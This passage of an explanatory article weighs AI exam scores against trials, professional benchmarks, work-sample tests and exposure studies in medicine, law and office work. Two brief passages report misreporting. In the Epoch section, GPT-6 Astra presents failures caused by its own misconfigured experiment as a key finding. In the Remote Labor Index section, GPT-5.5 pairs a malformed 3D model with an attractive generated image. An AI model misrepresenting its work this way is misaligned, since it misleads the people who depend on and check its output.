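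The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the result is compatible with a sizable benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

A power calculation shows how large a benefit the trial could have missed. Let p₁ be the failure rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

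n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148, or 0.0344, and the squared difference is 0.000025. The formula then gives about 10,800 patients per group.

The trial needed more patients than that because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this similarity would multiply the required number of patients by 1.5.

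| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, ignoring clustering | Patients per group, allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and its roughly 4,700 patients per group were enough for that. If AI Consult really lowered the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference.

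That fall matches the trial's best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so that reduction would mean about five fewer failures daily, with the model costing four cents per patient. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't show that AI Consult failed to help. But a very large benefit is unlikely, since halving the failure rate would give an odds ratio of about 0.50, which is outside the interval.

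The trial has other limits. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so the same tool might do more at a clinic with worse care. Clinicians with and without AI worked in the same buildings and may have shared what they learned, which would hide some of the effect. The model was a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. Newer models would probably give better advice, but that would help patients only if clinicians followed it.

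Deaths and hospital stays would be more objective outcomes, but they are rare in primary care. The trial recorded 6 deaths and 27 hospital stays. According to a later calculation, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

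## From the bar exam to legal work

Researchers can phone a patient two weeks after a visit and ask whether the treatment worked. Legal work rarely has such a clear outcome, since the better brief doesn't always win, so most studies have experts grade the documents instead. Graders also decide half of a bar exam score, and GPT-4's pass looks weakest on that half.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

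OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of bar exam takers. Eric Martínez tried to find one for his paper *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The examiners publish no percentiles for the Uniform Bar Examination, and states usually report only pass rates. In a footnote to an early draft, the team that gave GPT-4 the exam had mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts, and its February 2019 chart puts the 90th percentile at 300, close to the 298 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

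People who fail the bar exam in July often retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score in a February sitting was about 264, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile among July scores.

About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeaters, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would compare with first-time takers alone. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve. Their average on the multiple-choice part is 143.8 out of 200, and the examiners scale the written part to match, which makes the average total 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate and pass mark, and his results imply a value of about 35.5. GPT-4's score of 298 was therefore about 0.29 standard deviations above the average, or at about the 62nd percentile.

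The last step compared GPT-4 only with people who passed. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time takers, including the 31% who failed, so it beat (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. The published abstract gives 48%, but the results section gives 45%. The 48% matches the paper's estimate for a score of 300, so 45% is the better figure.

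| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

In every row, GPT-4 did worst on the essays and drafting, the parts closest to lawyers' daily work. The 15th percentile estimate is probably a little too low, because Martínez left out everyone with a written score below 135, even though some people pass with weak writing and strong multiple-choice answers.

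GPT-4's written score may have been too high. Bar examiners train their graders, give them a detailed point sheet for each question and have them practice on 30 sample essays until they agree. The team that tested GPT-4 instead compared its answers with good answers from Maryland whose scores aren't public, and its graders at first knew which answers were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers who graded some samples blind gave scores at least as high, but they apparently had no point sheet either. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's writing would fall below the 5th percentile among people who passed.

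The multiple-choice score is sounder. Martínez ran GPT-4 on that part 50 times, and it got 75.6% right on average, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% when it was simply asked to answer the question to 79.5% when it was given detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

This weakens the claim that GPT-4 outclassed most lawyers, though its score of 298 is still a pass, 28 points above the usual pass mark. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less on the bar exam than on a competitive admission test. Even among people, bar scores are only weakly related to later ratings of their work.

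### Two trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people with legal work. In the summer of 2023, a few months after GPT-4 passed the bar exam, sixty students at the University of Minnesota Law School each did four tasks that junior lawyers often get: drafting a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. The researchers randomly assigned which tasks each student could use GPT-4 for, gave the students several hours of training with it, and graded the work without knowing who had used it.

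GPT-4 barely changed the quality of the work. On a four-point grading scale, average grades rose by 0.17 for the complaint, 0.24 for the contract and 0.07 for the handbook section, and fell by 0.07 for the memo. It had a larger effect on speed, reducing the time taken by 24.1%, 32.1%, 21.1% and 11.8%. Where GPT-4 raised quality, weaker students gained the most. Fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time.

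Before seeing any grades, the students also recognized that GPT-4 had improved their speed more than the quality of their work, and they correctly identified the tasks where it had helped most. Users in the British medical trial, by contrast, could hardly tell a model's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. A law student who already knows what a contract should look like is in a better position to judge a draft.

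In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 127 upper-level law students. Some used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. Others used Vincent AI, which bases its answers on sources it finds in a legal database, and the rest worked without AI. This time both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

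Comparing the two sets of figures requires converting time saved into documents finished per hour. Someone who takes 32.1% less time can finish about 47% more documents in an hour (1 / 0.679 = 1.47), and someone who takes 11.8% less time can finish about 13% more. The second trial's gains look larger, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and students were different.

A bar exam pass could not have predicted this difference, because GPT-4 had already passed when it failed to improve the students' work much. A more precise exam score might have put o1-preview ahead of GPT-4, as the ranking inference would suggest, but it wouldn't have shown whether a student's memo would get better. The exam is even less informative about Vincent AI, because bar candidates answer from memory, while much of Vincent AI's value comes from looking things up.

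Schwarcz and colleagues found that one of the two newer tools, o1-preview, deepened the legal analysis, while the other, Vincent AI, avoided adding hallucinations, which are statements or sources that a model makes up. However, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools with a search function.

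### Questions from lawyers and their clients

Both trials measured students working with AI. Other tests give the model a lawyer's question and grade the answer it produces alone. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built one such test, PRBench, with 182 professionals in law and finance. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025, *PRBench*) asked the professionals for questions that they or their clients would really ask, and discouraged anything that resembled an exam.

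The legal half has 500 questions. For each one, a lawyer wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. In a simplified example, a question has criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a penalty of 8 for citing an irrelevant statute. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but cites the statute gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of 20 possible points, a score of 0.3. A client could lose money by relying on that statute, though a bar exam essay grader might overlook it.

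In November 2025 the best model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 0.37 on the harder half of the legal questions. Akyürek and colleagues had chosen that half because the tested models did worst on those questions, so the low score partly reflects the selection. The top score on all 500 questions was 0.50. Models often got the law wrong, or reached the right conclusion but left out important steps. A supervising lawyer would then have to redo the reasoning to find out whether the conclusion was safe to use.

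Scores have risen since then. Muse Spark 1.3 now leads Scale AI's *PRBench Legal* leaderboard with 61.2 out of 100. The leaderboard seems to cover all 500 questions, since GPT-5 Pro's 49.9 there matches the 0.50 from 2025. The fair comparison is therefore between 50 and 61, and comparing the new 61 with the old 37 would greatly exaggerate the progress.

Surprisingly, some newer models score lower than older ones from the same company. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1, well below OpenAI's older GPT-5 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.0, almost ten points below Claude Fable 5.1. The newer models may actually give worse legal advice, or they may give shorter answers that meet fewer of the criteria. Either way, a firm that bought the newest model would not get the one that scores best on this test.

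An academic test of legal reasoning would not help the firm much either. Vals AI's *LegalBench* page, updated in October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon in the top three places, with scores between 88.3% and 88.6%, a difference too small to matter. On PRBench, which uses the sort of questions that clients ask, the same three models score 52.6, 58.8 and 49.4, a spread of more than nine points.

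PRBench can't show whether a model performs at a lawyer's level without scores from lawyers. A lawyer who answered the same question in a chat window would probably miss some of the 10 to 30 criteria too, so a score of 61 could be above or below a professional's standard.

### Writing a judgment in Poland

In 2025 Poland's public procurement office let AI systems sit the entrance exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over government contracts. Candidates must already have passed a professional legal exam and have five years' experience, and 13 places were open that year. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, took the exam. They took it after the human candidates, within the same time limits and on questions the researchers had not seen,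 and the official committee marked their work.

The first part was 50 multiple-choice questions on procurement and civil law. With a system that looked up statutes and past rulings, GPT-4.1 got 74% right and Bielik 70%. Claude got 40%, mainly because rate limits left it time for only 30 questions, 20 of which it got right. The committee was unimpressed and thought a person allowed to look up the law would have got everything right.

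In the second part, the models had to write a reasoned judgment from the facts of a dispute, and none of them passed. Karp and colleagues describe invented material, wrong citations of the law and weak arguments. GPT-4.1 failed even though it had been excellent at small parts of the same job. On 101 past cases, it answered yes-or-no questions about procedure, such as whether the appellant had sent a copy of the appeal to the other side, with an average accuracy of 98.6%.

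Karp and colleagues report the same pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly at drafting a petition. With GPT-4's weak essays, that makes three countries where models were better at choosing answers than writing them. All the models in these studies are now old, so their failures are poor evidence about what the best model of late 2026 could write.

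The Polish team also had GPT-4o mark the written judgments, and its marks often differed from the committee's. PRBench also uses an AI model as its grader. Scale AI found that this grader agreed with human experts about 80% of the time, as often as two experts agreed with each other. But its task is easier, because it decides whether an answer meets one narrow criterion at a time. GPT-4o had to award up to 30 points for something as broad as the analysis of the facts.

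### Invented cases in court

The most visible failures of AI in legal work are citations of cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It grew from an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

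New cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin's database lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. He attributes the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. But the recent figures will probably rise, because he evidently finds many cases months after the decision. The total now includes 944 cases from before 2026, about a third more than the database held at the end of 2025.

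The count also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and Hicks notes that many of these people use AI because they can't get a lawyer. They are relying on the level inference, whether they know it or not, and have no supervisor to catch mistakes.

Lawyers using specialist products get caught too. Charlotin lists a California case from April 2026 in which a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a legal AI assistant, cited one invented case and misrepresented another, and had to pay $1,001. Other penalties are much heavier:

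- Georgia's highest court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the trial court's order in the case.
- A lawyer in Alabama had to pay $17,200 and was referred to the bar.
- A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.
- A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

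Points on a bar exam add up, so a good answer on contracts makes up for a bad one on evidence, whereas citing 19 real cases in a brief doesn't make up for citing one fake case. GPT-4 got about 49 of the 200 multiple-choice questions wrong and still scored 158 on that part, above the 135 that is half of the usual pass mark for the whole exam.

Small error rates also add up. If a model invents each citation with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the result for a brief with 20 citations and for a firm that files 500 such briefs a year without checking them.

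| Citations invented | Briefs with at least one fake | Affected briefs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 64% | 321 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10 |

A model that is right 99% of the time would score extremely well on any licensing exam, but this firm would still be in trouble with a court almost twice a week. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, so somewhat fewer briefs would be affected.

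The obvious remedy is to look up every case, but that takes time. Suppose a brief takes five hours to write without AI, and AI saves 24% of that, or 72 minutes. If a lawyer then spends three minutes checking each of 20 citations, the checking takes up an hour of the time saved. Software can do some of this checking faster by comparing citations with court records. Hicks describes free tools that do this from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published her article.

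Such tools can confirm that a case exists, but AI also makes mistakes that are harder to spot, including arguments that hurt the client. A lawyer has to understand the case to notice them. These mistakes are also less likely to appear in Charlotin's database, because a judge who rejects a weak argument may not know that a model wrote it.

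## Do tests built from real work predict better than exams?

A firm can give a model some of its work and look at the result, rather than guess from exam scores how the model would do. Work-sample tests do this with tasks from many jobs. Leading models get over 90% on graduate-level science questions but have scored anywhere from 3% to 74% on work-sample tests.

### How four of the tests work

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote in Excel from a price list and looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. A grader spends over an hour on each blind comparison of a model's work with a professional's. The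 headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

The Remote Labor Index comes from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because some very large projects raise the averages. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

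APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take an expert about two hours on average. In one, the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law. The relevant documents are in a file system that also holds another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts. The tasks' creators used AI models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how much this made them differ from ordinary work.

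For Agents' Last Exam, experts in 55 fields submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Sun and colleagues reject tasks that are too small, such as applying a color filter to a video. They would accept moving a running cheetah into footage of a race, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out of every frame and match the colors. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software. A program compares the agent's files with a reference the agent can't see.

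In February 2026, the best scores Brand and Burnham found were 74% on GDPval (by GPT-5.2 Pro), and 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (both by Claude Opus 4.6). Those models are now several generations old. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard with 45.9%.

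| Test | Human time per task | Who or what grades the work | Best score, with its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Professionals in the same occupation | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours on average | An AI model with a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | Three human evaluators | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Days or weeks | A program with a reference answer | 45.9% (November 2026) |

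The two February figures are probably well below what the best models could score now.

The 45.9% can't be compared directly with the figure of under 1% from Sun and colleagues, which was an average over many agents on the hardest tier only. The best agent in their paper, which ran on GPT-5.5, scored under 10% on that tier and under 50% on the easiest one. The leaderboard covers 122 public tasks, which developers could have trained on. The top scores are also close together. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 56 tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 53 each, and GPT-6 Astra completed 52.

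### Why models that ace exams score so differently here

Task length doesn't explain the results in the table very well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the four, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Length does predict difficulty in some fields, such as coding.

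Larger projects have more parts that can go wrong, and small error rates add up across them, as they do across the citations in a legal brief. The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard gives some idea of how much this matters. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% with partial credit, more than 30 points above the share of tasks it fully completes.

The kind of file a test asks for matters too. A model can answer an exam question with a letter or a few paragraphs, but the Remote Labor Index mostly asks for things like 3D models, videos and floor plans, because its projects were chosen so that evaluators could judge them by eye or ear. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Scale Labs found poor quality, such as childlike drawings, in 45.6% of the failures; incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early, in 35.7%; and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%.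 Some failures had more than one of these problems. The few successes were mostly in audio, logos and advertising images, report writing and data retrieval.

The software around the models probably caused some of the early failures. The first agents had one hour per project, and their computers lacked much of the software they needed. In the July round, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. So the rise from 4% to 15.8% reflects better tools as well as better models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the same kind of tools as Fable 5, so much of the difference between those two probably comes from the models. However, Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

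Tools can matter just as much in office work. Snorkel AI also lists results for MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra completed 16 of the 101 tasks when it ran in Codex, the company's coding tool, and 8 when it ran in ChatGPT. A bank that bought access to Astra because of its Codex score would get worse results than it expected if its analysts used ChatGPT.

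The tests also differ in how much irrelevant material surrounds the task. Bar exam questions contain the facts needed to answer them, as do the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In APEX-Agents, those facts are mixed in with duplicate files and half-finished projects. Artificial Analysis goes further in its AA-Briefcase test, which spreads projects lasting several weeks over thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. The same model scores about 88% on LegalBench, an academic test of legal reasoning. AA-Briefcase also has long projects and strict grading, so the 3% doesn't show the effect of the irrelevant material alone. Patwardhan and colleagues isolated a similar factor and found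 that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the instructions gave them less context.

### What the scores say about a human level

A GDPval score is the share of comparisons with professionals' work that a model wins or ties, so 74% is a better result than it would be on an exam. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. With the same share of ties, two equally good professionals would each win 43% of the time and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that, so the level inference seems to hold on these tasks, under these conditions.

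The other tests have different standards, so their percentages don't show that the work is harder. The standard on the Remote Labor Index is a finished project by a freelancer with at least 2,000 hours and $23,000 in earnings on Upwork, and a second good freelancer wouldn't match it every time. On APEX-Agents, a lawyer might also miss some of the listed facts. A firm would need to know how its own staff score before it could call 30% or 16% below human level.

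Grading is also somewhat unreliable. Two experts comparing the same GDPval work agree 71% of the time. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

Grading with an AI model would be cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, calibrated it on human verdicts about older models, and then used it to grade newer ones.

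| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

A judge has to open a project in the right program and inspect it to catch its flaws, and AI agents are still bad at this. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model along with an attractive picture from an image generator, so someone who looked only at the picture would think the work was good.

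The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. That made it good enough for comparing models, but it graded far too generously to measure how well they did the work, even though the tasks were real freelance jobs. Similarly, Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval in which an AI model compares the models' work only with each other's, so the results can show which model is better but not whether any of them matches a professional.

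APEX-Agents has less of this problem, because its AI grader only has to check whether an answer contains particular facts.

### What a realistic task still leaves out

In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the model gets one prompt, works alone and hands in its files. It can't ask what the client meant or get comments on a draft. It has all the information it needs and, except in APEX-Agents, little else.

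The tasks are also separate from any real company's policies, processes and strategy. A consultant may know that a client rejected a similar plan last year, or that the finance director hates long presentations, but a benchmark task doesn't include this background. The builders remove confidential and personal data, which may make the files simpler than the originals. GDPval leaves out tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication between people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work with direct client contact, such as tutoring.

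GDPval has some smaller problems that will get worse as it ages. Its tasks often need current web pages, and some have already disappeared. About 5% of the public tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One calls for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can look up what happened has an advantage the human expert didn't have.

Brand and Burnham expect that if models reached near-perfect scores, workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers now do with coding agents.

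Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP or from the government's list of occupations, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. Because AI's effects are uneven, they think a test of the best models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection seems suited to following the leading models but not to estimating how AI will affect a typical office worker.

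Even a broad test may include very few tasks from a particular job. Of the 122 public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, 19 are in business and finance and only two are legal. In one of the two, the agent has to compute fees from a billing register. A law firm would learn almost nothing from the overall score about how well an agent drafts legal documents.

### One employer's own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the capability index described earlier, has tried to avoid some of these limits by testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. For each task, Epoch listed what it would expect from an employee and counted how many of those expectations each model met. A model would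 need to meet all of them before Epoch could hand the task over.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. The models may also have met mostly the easier expectations. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

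In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low during a pilot experiment, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished write-up could easily have believed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's general index, but Fable 5.2 scored 82% on Epoch's work and Astra scored 65%. An employer who relied on the index would not have expected this gap. Two Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center, so whether AI has reached a human level on that task depends partly on whether it is compared with a contractor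 or an employee.

With so few tasks, the 17-point gap is a rough estimate. Suppose the November test also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks. The standard error of the average gap would be 30 / √11, or about 9 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −1 to 35. If the standard deviation were only 15 points, the interval would run from about 8 to 26, and Fable 5.2's lead would be clear.

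The lack of any complete success is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that could do one in ten of Epoch's tasks to the required standard would still fail all 11 about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and removing tasks that AI can do leaves the ones it is more likely to fail.

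Epoch is also an unusual employer because its staff research AI. A 17-point lead on their work may not carry over to a hospital or an insurance company, or even to other tests of difficult professional work. In the same month, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. A company would probably choose Fable 5.2 if it read only Epoch's results and Astra if it read only the GDPx results.

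### What a firm can do with the results

Work-sample tests have a smaller advantage over exams in ranking models than their realism suggests. Zhu found that exam scores and work scores are strongly correlated across models. The disagreement between Epoch and GDPx suggests that a firm choosing between two leading models should test them on its own work, even if it can run only a dozen tasks.

Work-sample tests are much more useful than exams for the level inference. They compare a model's work with a professional's and show what goes wrong, such as a missing file or a false finding. They also give a firm a number it can use in decisions. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model to do a task, checks the result, and does the task themselves if the result isn't good enough. In a simplified version, let H be the hours the task takes a person, R the hours it takes to check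 the model's work, and p the chance that the work is good enough. The expected time with one attempt is R + (1 − p)H, so the model saves time on average when p is greater than R/H.

A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours, and checking the model's work might take one. The model saves time if more than one attempt in seven is good enough. At a success rate of 74%, the expected time falls from 7 hours to about 2.8. You can't work out that success rate from a bar exam score, because nobody knows how often a model with a given score writes a usable contract. But the calculation assumes that the professional notices every bad result, and a false finding like GPT-6 Astra's is easy to miss.

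Cost can also change the answer. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on each of 100 Remote Labor Index projects, the total would be $15,000 for about 16 acceptable ones, or about $950 each. The freelancers charged $633 on average. Fable 5 didn't always use its full budget, so the real cost would be lower, but paying someone to find the acceptable projects would add to it.

Researchers have done little to test whether higher scores on these tests lead to better business results. Brand and Burnham's prediction that better-scoring models will be more useful in practice is plausible, but the studies of GDPval described earlier compared it with other tests, not with a company's costs, errors or sales. A company could test whether GDPval scores predict business results by randomly assigning models with different scores to similar teams and comparing how much work clients accepted, how much the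 teams had to redo and what the work cost. For now the evidence includes single cases like Epoch's charts, a task that a model passed in the test and that Epoch now partly automates in its daily work.

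## Have exam passes been followed by changes in productivity and jobs?

Epoch AI could use its test result to change its own work because the test was its own charting task. The link between a bar exam pass and a law firm's staffing is much less direct. For GPT-4's score to lead to a lawyer losing a job, the model would have to be able to do some of the lawyer's tasks, and lawyers would have to use it for them. Each lawyer's output per hour would then have to rise, and firms would have to respond by hiring fewer lawyers instead of taking on more work.

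Higher productivity doesn't always lead employers to cut jobs. If each lawyer produces 25% more, a firm needs 20% fewer lawyers for the same amount of work (1 / 1.25 = 0.8). But if lower fees bring in 40% more work, it needs 12% more lawyers than before (1.4 / 1.25 = 1.12). An exam score doesn't indicate how much more legal work people would buy at a lower price.

### What exposure measures count

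Economists use exposure measures to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could affect. Felten, Raj and Seamans built an early measure from areas of AI where benchmarks had recorded progress, such as image recognition and language modeling. They asked crowd workers how relevant each area was to 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension. They then averaged the answers into a score for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities it needs most, as rated by O*NET, a US government database. In a 2023 version for language modeling alone, telemarketers ranked as the most exposed occupation and legal services as the most exposed industry.

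This method resembles the reasoning behind reports of exam passes, which is that AI is good at reading and lawyers read a lot, so AI will affect lawyers. The score is the same whether AI would replace lawyers or help them do more.

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks instead of abilities in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. They concluded that language models alone could affect over half the tasks in only 1.8% of US occupations, but in almost 50% with the extra software. Most of the commonly quoted exposure therefore depends on products that did not exist when the researchers rated the tasks.

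Neither measure involves giving a model the task and looking at the result. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) calls the conclusions of studies based on such measures speculative for this reason. In the paper, an AI model wrote practical exams for tasks in business, management and computing jobs, then graded other models' answers. Only 149 of 2,058 core tasks (7%) were suitable for a text-only exam. The leading models' median scores on those were 65% to 79%. Average scores rose from 40.5% for models from 2024 to 66% for models from 2025, but the exams left out most of each job.

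Earlier forecasts of this kind give some reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

### How much of that work people do with AI

Anthropic compared Eloundou's ratings with records of what people use Claude for. Its measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough in their work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. The table applies both measures to an invented accounting job with four tasks that take equal time.

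| Task | Eloundou score | Recorded use | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | 1 | People hand it over | 1 |
| Explaining tax rules to clients | 1 | People and Claude share it | 0.5 |
| Reconciling accounts | 0.5 | Too little to count | 0 |
| Checking stock in a warehouse | 0 | None | 0 |
| Average | 0.63 | | 0.38 |

The real gap is larger, with theoretical coverage of 94% in computer and mathematical occupations and observed coverage of 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed coverage, at 75%. About 30% of workers have none, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Wan and colleagues likewise found little use of AI on 79% of the tasks where they predicted large savings.

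Legal restrictions, special software and the need for a person to check the output can keep use low. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed. Anthropic agreed that a model could speed it up but had not seen Claude do it. The figures cover only Claude, so they leave out work done with ChatGPT or Gemini.

For the latest report in the series, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were usually higher than observed exposure for their occupation and lower than theoretical exposure. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, and often said that AI lacked judgment or knowledge of the context. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most of their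 tasks within a year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so the sample is far from typical.

Using AI for a task doesn't guarantee success either. In January 2026 Anthropic recalculated occupations' exposure to account for how often Claude succeeded at each task and how important the task was to the job. Large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects were still exposed, but the estimates for other occupations changed.

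### Experienced programmers with and without AI

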